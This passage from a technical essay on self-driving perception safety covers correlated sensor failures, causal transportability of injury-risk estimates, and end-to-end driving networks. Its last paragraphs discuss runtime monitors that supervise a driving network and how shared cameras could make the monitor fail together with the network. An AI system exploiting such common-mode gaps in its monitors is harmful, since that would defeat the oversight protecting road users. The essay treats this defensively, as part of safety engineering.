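The true figure is therefore about 251 per million, more than 100 times the estimate. About 250 of those happen in smoke, which is present on only one approach in 1,000.

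Whether a new sensor shares the others' weaknesses matters far more than the total number of sensors. Adding a third sensor that also misses half of all cars in smoke would halve the joint misses, to about 125 per million. Adding a radar that missed one car in 1,000 regardless of smoke would reduce them to about 0.25 per million.

The example also shows that engineers need to be exact about where in the software they define the error. If they define it as "the camera misses a stopped car", the outcome depends heavily on the cause. When glare affects only the camera, the lidar also misses the car one time in 1,000. In smoke, the lidar also misses the car half the time, so a camera miss is 500 times as likely to leave the planner with an apparently empty lane. If engineers define the error as "no stopped car on the planner's list", glare and smoke can lead to the same outcome and differ only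 in how often they produce it.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for the effect of shared failures. If two parts each fail with a small probability *p*, and their failures have a correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 means the two always fail together. The correlation in the smoke example is only about 0.17.

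Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations between pairs of image-recognition networks. The correlation was 0.71 for two networks trained on the same pictures of handwritten letters. Training them on different pictures reduced it to 0.58, but giving them different designs made almost no difference. If the camera and lidar had a correlation of 0.6, adding the lidar would reduce misses only from about 1,500 to 900 per million. Real sensors would probably do better, because a camera and a lidar collect different information, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not apply directly to such pairs. But they also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough would take about as much test data as proving the whole system safe directly.

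Engineers can reduce shared failures by dividing perception into independent channels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that mud on a single lens could disable a channel that needs camera, radar and lidar together. A car that can also drive on radar and lidar alone would cope with the mud, but it would be less well protected against software faults, which can freeze or delay data before the car combines them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore recommends including such dependencies in the risk assessment, instead of multiplying failure rates as though the sensors failed independently.

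### Transportability

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to apply the results of a trial in one city to patients in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a theory of *transportability*, which gives rules for deciding when an experiment's result holds in a different population. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects and a marker wherever the two populations may differ. Whether the result carries over depends on where the markers are in the diagram.

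Pearl and Bareinboim were not writing about cars, but the transfer condition fits a diagram with three nodes. The first node stands for whatever differs between the underlying causes of two failures:

```
cause → perception error → harm
```

In this diagram, the cause affects harm only by producing the error. The effect of the error on harm is then the same for both causes, and engineers can reuse what they know about it. Now suppose the cause also affects harm directly, as ice does by weakening the brakes:

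```
cause → perception error → harm
  |                          ↑
  +--------------------------+
```

The known effect no longer carries over by itself, so without further information engineers have to measure it again for the new cause. They cannot tell from the diagram alone which version is right. If they leave out the second arrow, they are making an assumption that they have to defend with evidence about brakes, sensors and traffic. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Drawing the diagram makes the assumption public, so other people can check whether an arrow is missing.

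Sometimes engineers can correct for the difference. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a treatment works differently at different ages, and New York has an older population than Los Angeles, where the trial took place. Researchers can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers. Engineers could do the same with types of road:

P(injury | error, new cause) = sum over road types of P(injury | error, road type) × P(road type | error, new cause)

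Suppose late detections lead to impacts at 14 mph on side streets and 30 mph on main roads. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an adult's risk of serious injury is 9 per cent at 14 mph and 51 per cent at 30 mph. If a known cause produces 90 per cent of its late detections on side streets, the average risk is 13 per cent. If a new cause produces 30 per cent of its late detections there, the average risk is 38 per cent. Engineers can calculate the new cause's average risk before it has injured anyone.

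The correction works only if the chosen variable affects the harm. Pearl and Bareinboim show that adjusting for language skills instead of age can go wrong, because people with the same skills may differ in age between the two cities. The weather field in US crash reports has the same weakness. It may record "rain" for both a light shower and a flooded road, but crash severity depends on the tyres' grip.

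Engineers can also correct for a change in something that happens after the error, such as impact speed. Suppose that when a car detects a pedestrian late on a dry road, 70 per cent of impacts are at 6 mph and the rest at 14 mph, giving a risk of serious injury of about 5 per cent. If 40 per cent of impacts on ice are at 14 mph and 60 per cent at 21 mph, the risk is about 17 per cent. Engineers need new data on impact speeds, but they can keep the same curve relating impact speed to injury risk. This works only if the new cause changes only how the error affects speed, not, for instance, which pedestrians the car hits.

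Error injection could show less harm than crash records even if both are accurate. When engineers inject an error, they measure the effect of the error itself in conditions they have chosen. Crash records show what happened when the error arose naturally, possibly in fog that also made driving more dangerous.

The standard theory either finds a formula for carrying a result over or proves that none exists. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, calculate a range for the answer when an exact one is impossible, even with no data from the new setting, as with a cause nobody has yet encountered. In their tests, which included simulated data and a real ecological dataset, the range contained the true answer as long as they allowed for a large enough difference between the settings. Engineers would have to choose that allowance themselves,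 and if they underestimate how different a new cause could be, the range will be too narrow.

### Analysing the error or tracing the cause

Engineers who analyse errors without regard to cause can prepare for causes they haven't thought of. If a car cannot safely lose track of the vehicle ahead for two seconds, that is worth knowing whether the cause is dust, a bad software update or an insect on the lens. The 2020 paper on separate sensing channels similarly argues that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident. Engineers can then concentrate on a limited number of dangerous errors instead of trying to list every possible cause.

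Engineers need to know what caused an error to repair it or forecast how often it will happen. They can estimate how often glare will occur from the position of the sun, and smoke from records of fires, while a software flaw may disappear with the next update. Knowing the cause also helps them find other ways it affects the car, since they are unlikely to ask about wet brakes if they do not know it was raining.

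Supporters of the error-based approach can reply that some remedies work without a diagnosis, as the restrictions on Waymo's cars did, and that engineers can count how often an error happens. Counting works well for common errors in familiar conditions. In the smoke example, however, a test of 1,000 approaches in ordinary driving would have a 78 per cent chance of containing no joint miss. An engineer who suspected smoke and tested ten approaches in it would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one.

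Counts also lose much of their value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a worked example in which a car completes 1,000 driving scenarios without failure in autumn and winter, and engineers want to reuse that record for spring and summer in the same city. They are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult scenarios are less common then, but the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The method is deliberately cautious and the numbers are illustrative, but this is a large reduction for a change of season with the same car and the same roads. Reusing summer evidence for winter would be harder to justify, because conditions would be worse.

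Supporters of the error-based approach can still object, with good reason, that the engineer had to think of smoke in the first place. Before October 2023, some Cruise staff would have thought it absurd to test for another car throwing a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. Engineers can protect against such ignorance by assuming the worst outcome for every dangerous error, as Salay and colleagues did when they set the crash rate to 1. But the argument then depends entirely on how rarely the error happens, which is the part that depends most on causes. The error-based approach is therefore better for deciding which errors a car must be able to survive, but it is a poor basis for promising that those errors will be rare.

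### Cars with no list of objects

A purely end-to-end network may have no list of objects, and therefore no middle node in the diagram. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) gives the main argument for this design: training the whole system to drive well avoids the errors that build up from training perception, tracking and planning separately. But "the same missed detection" may have no definite meaning in such a car.

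According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), developers of end-to-end models increasingly keep intermediate outputs such as detections, tracks and maps, partly to make the models easier to interpret. Engineers could state the transfer condition in terms of these outputs. But in a mixed design like Waymo's, the planner also uses numbers that are not in the list of objects, and the cause can also lead to harm through those numbers.

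Engineers could test for this by deleting a car from the list and changing nothing else. If the network still brakes, it is getting information about the car some other way, and the list is not a sound basis for comparing causes. Transportability also requires both settings to have the same variables. A result about missed detections in a car with separate perception software therefore has no direct equivalent in a car that never reports detections.

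Without a usable list, engineers can compare the car's motion instead:

P(harm | motion, situation, cause) = P(harm | motion, situation)

This version is easier to satisfy, because a car that runs a red light at 30 mph is equally dangerous to someone crossing whether it failed to detect the light or detected it and kept going. It is also less useful for prediction, because engineers must know how the car will move before they can apply it. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two end-to-end models in 100 simulated scenarios, 75 of them involving roadworks. Both models had trouble with narrowed lanes, responded unsafely when pedestrians stepped out late, and ran red lights even in clear, sunny weather, so bad visibility cannot explain why they ran the lights. Either the models did not recognise the signals or they recognised them and drove on, and the remedy would depend on which happened.

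Safety cases for these systems have begun to move in the same direction. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one for SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images in a simulator and follows instructions in ordinary language. The paper lists five functions of the system, only one of which is processing the camera's information properly. Most of the argument concerns whether the model carries out safe instructions and refuses dangerous ones in nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and approaching an intersection. This suits a car that might obey an instruction to reverse towards a pedestrian. But if the model does reverse, engineers can learn little from the argument about whether it misunderstood the instruction or failed to detect the person, which they would need to know to estimate how often it will happen again.

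Engineers can also start from the disturbance and analyze its effect on steering. *Testing Between the Test Cases* proves limits on how a steering network responds to a disturbance, including at intensities between those tested. The proof covers only the disturbances in its mathematical description, so a limit proved for one kind of image degradation would not apply to the network's response to an unfamiliar vehicle. The consequences of a steering error of a given size and duration could still carry over from one cause to another, as long as speed, grip and traffic were the same.

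Proofs like this are still unusual. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that public evidence of safety consists mainly of benchmark results, and suggests adding mechanisms that monitor or constrain the network while it drives. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a similar argument to Axios, saying that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument because its rivals rely more heavily on single networks.

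A monitor with its own perception software would reintroduce a list of objects, and engineers could again ask what happens when an object is missing from it. The monitor would need to fail for different reasons from the network it supervises. If both use the same cameras, low sun could blind both at once, and multiplying their separate failure rates would be as misleading as it was for the two sensors in smoke.
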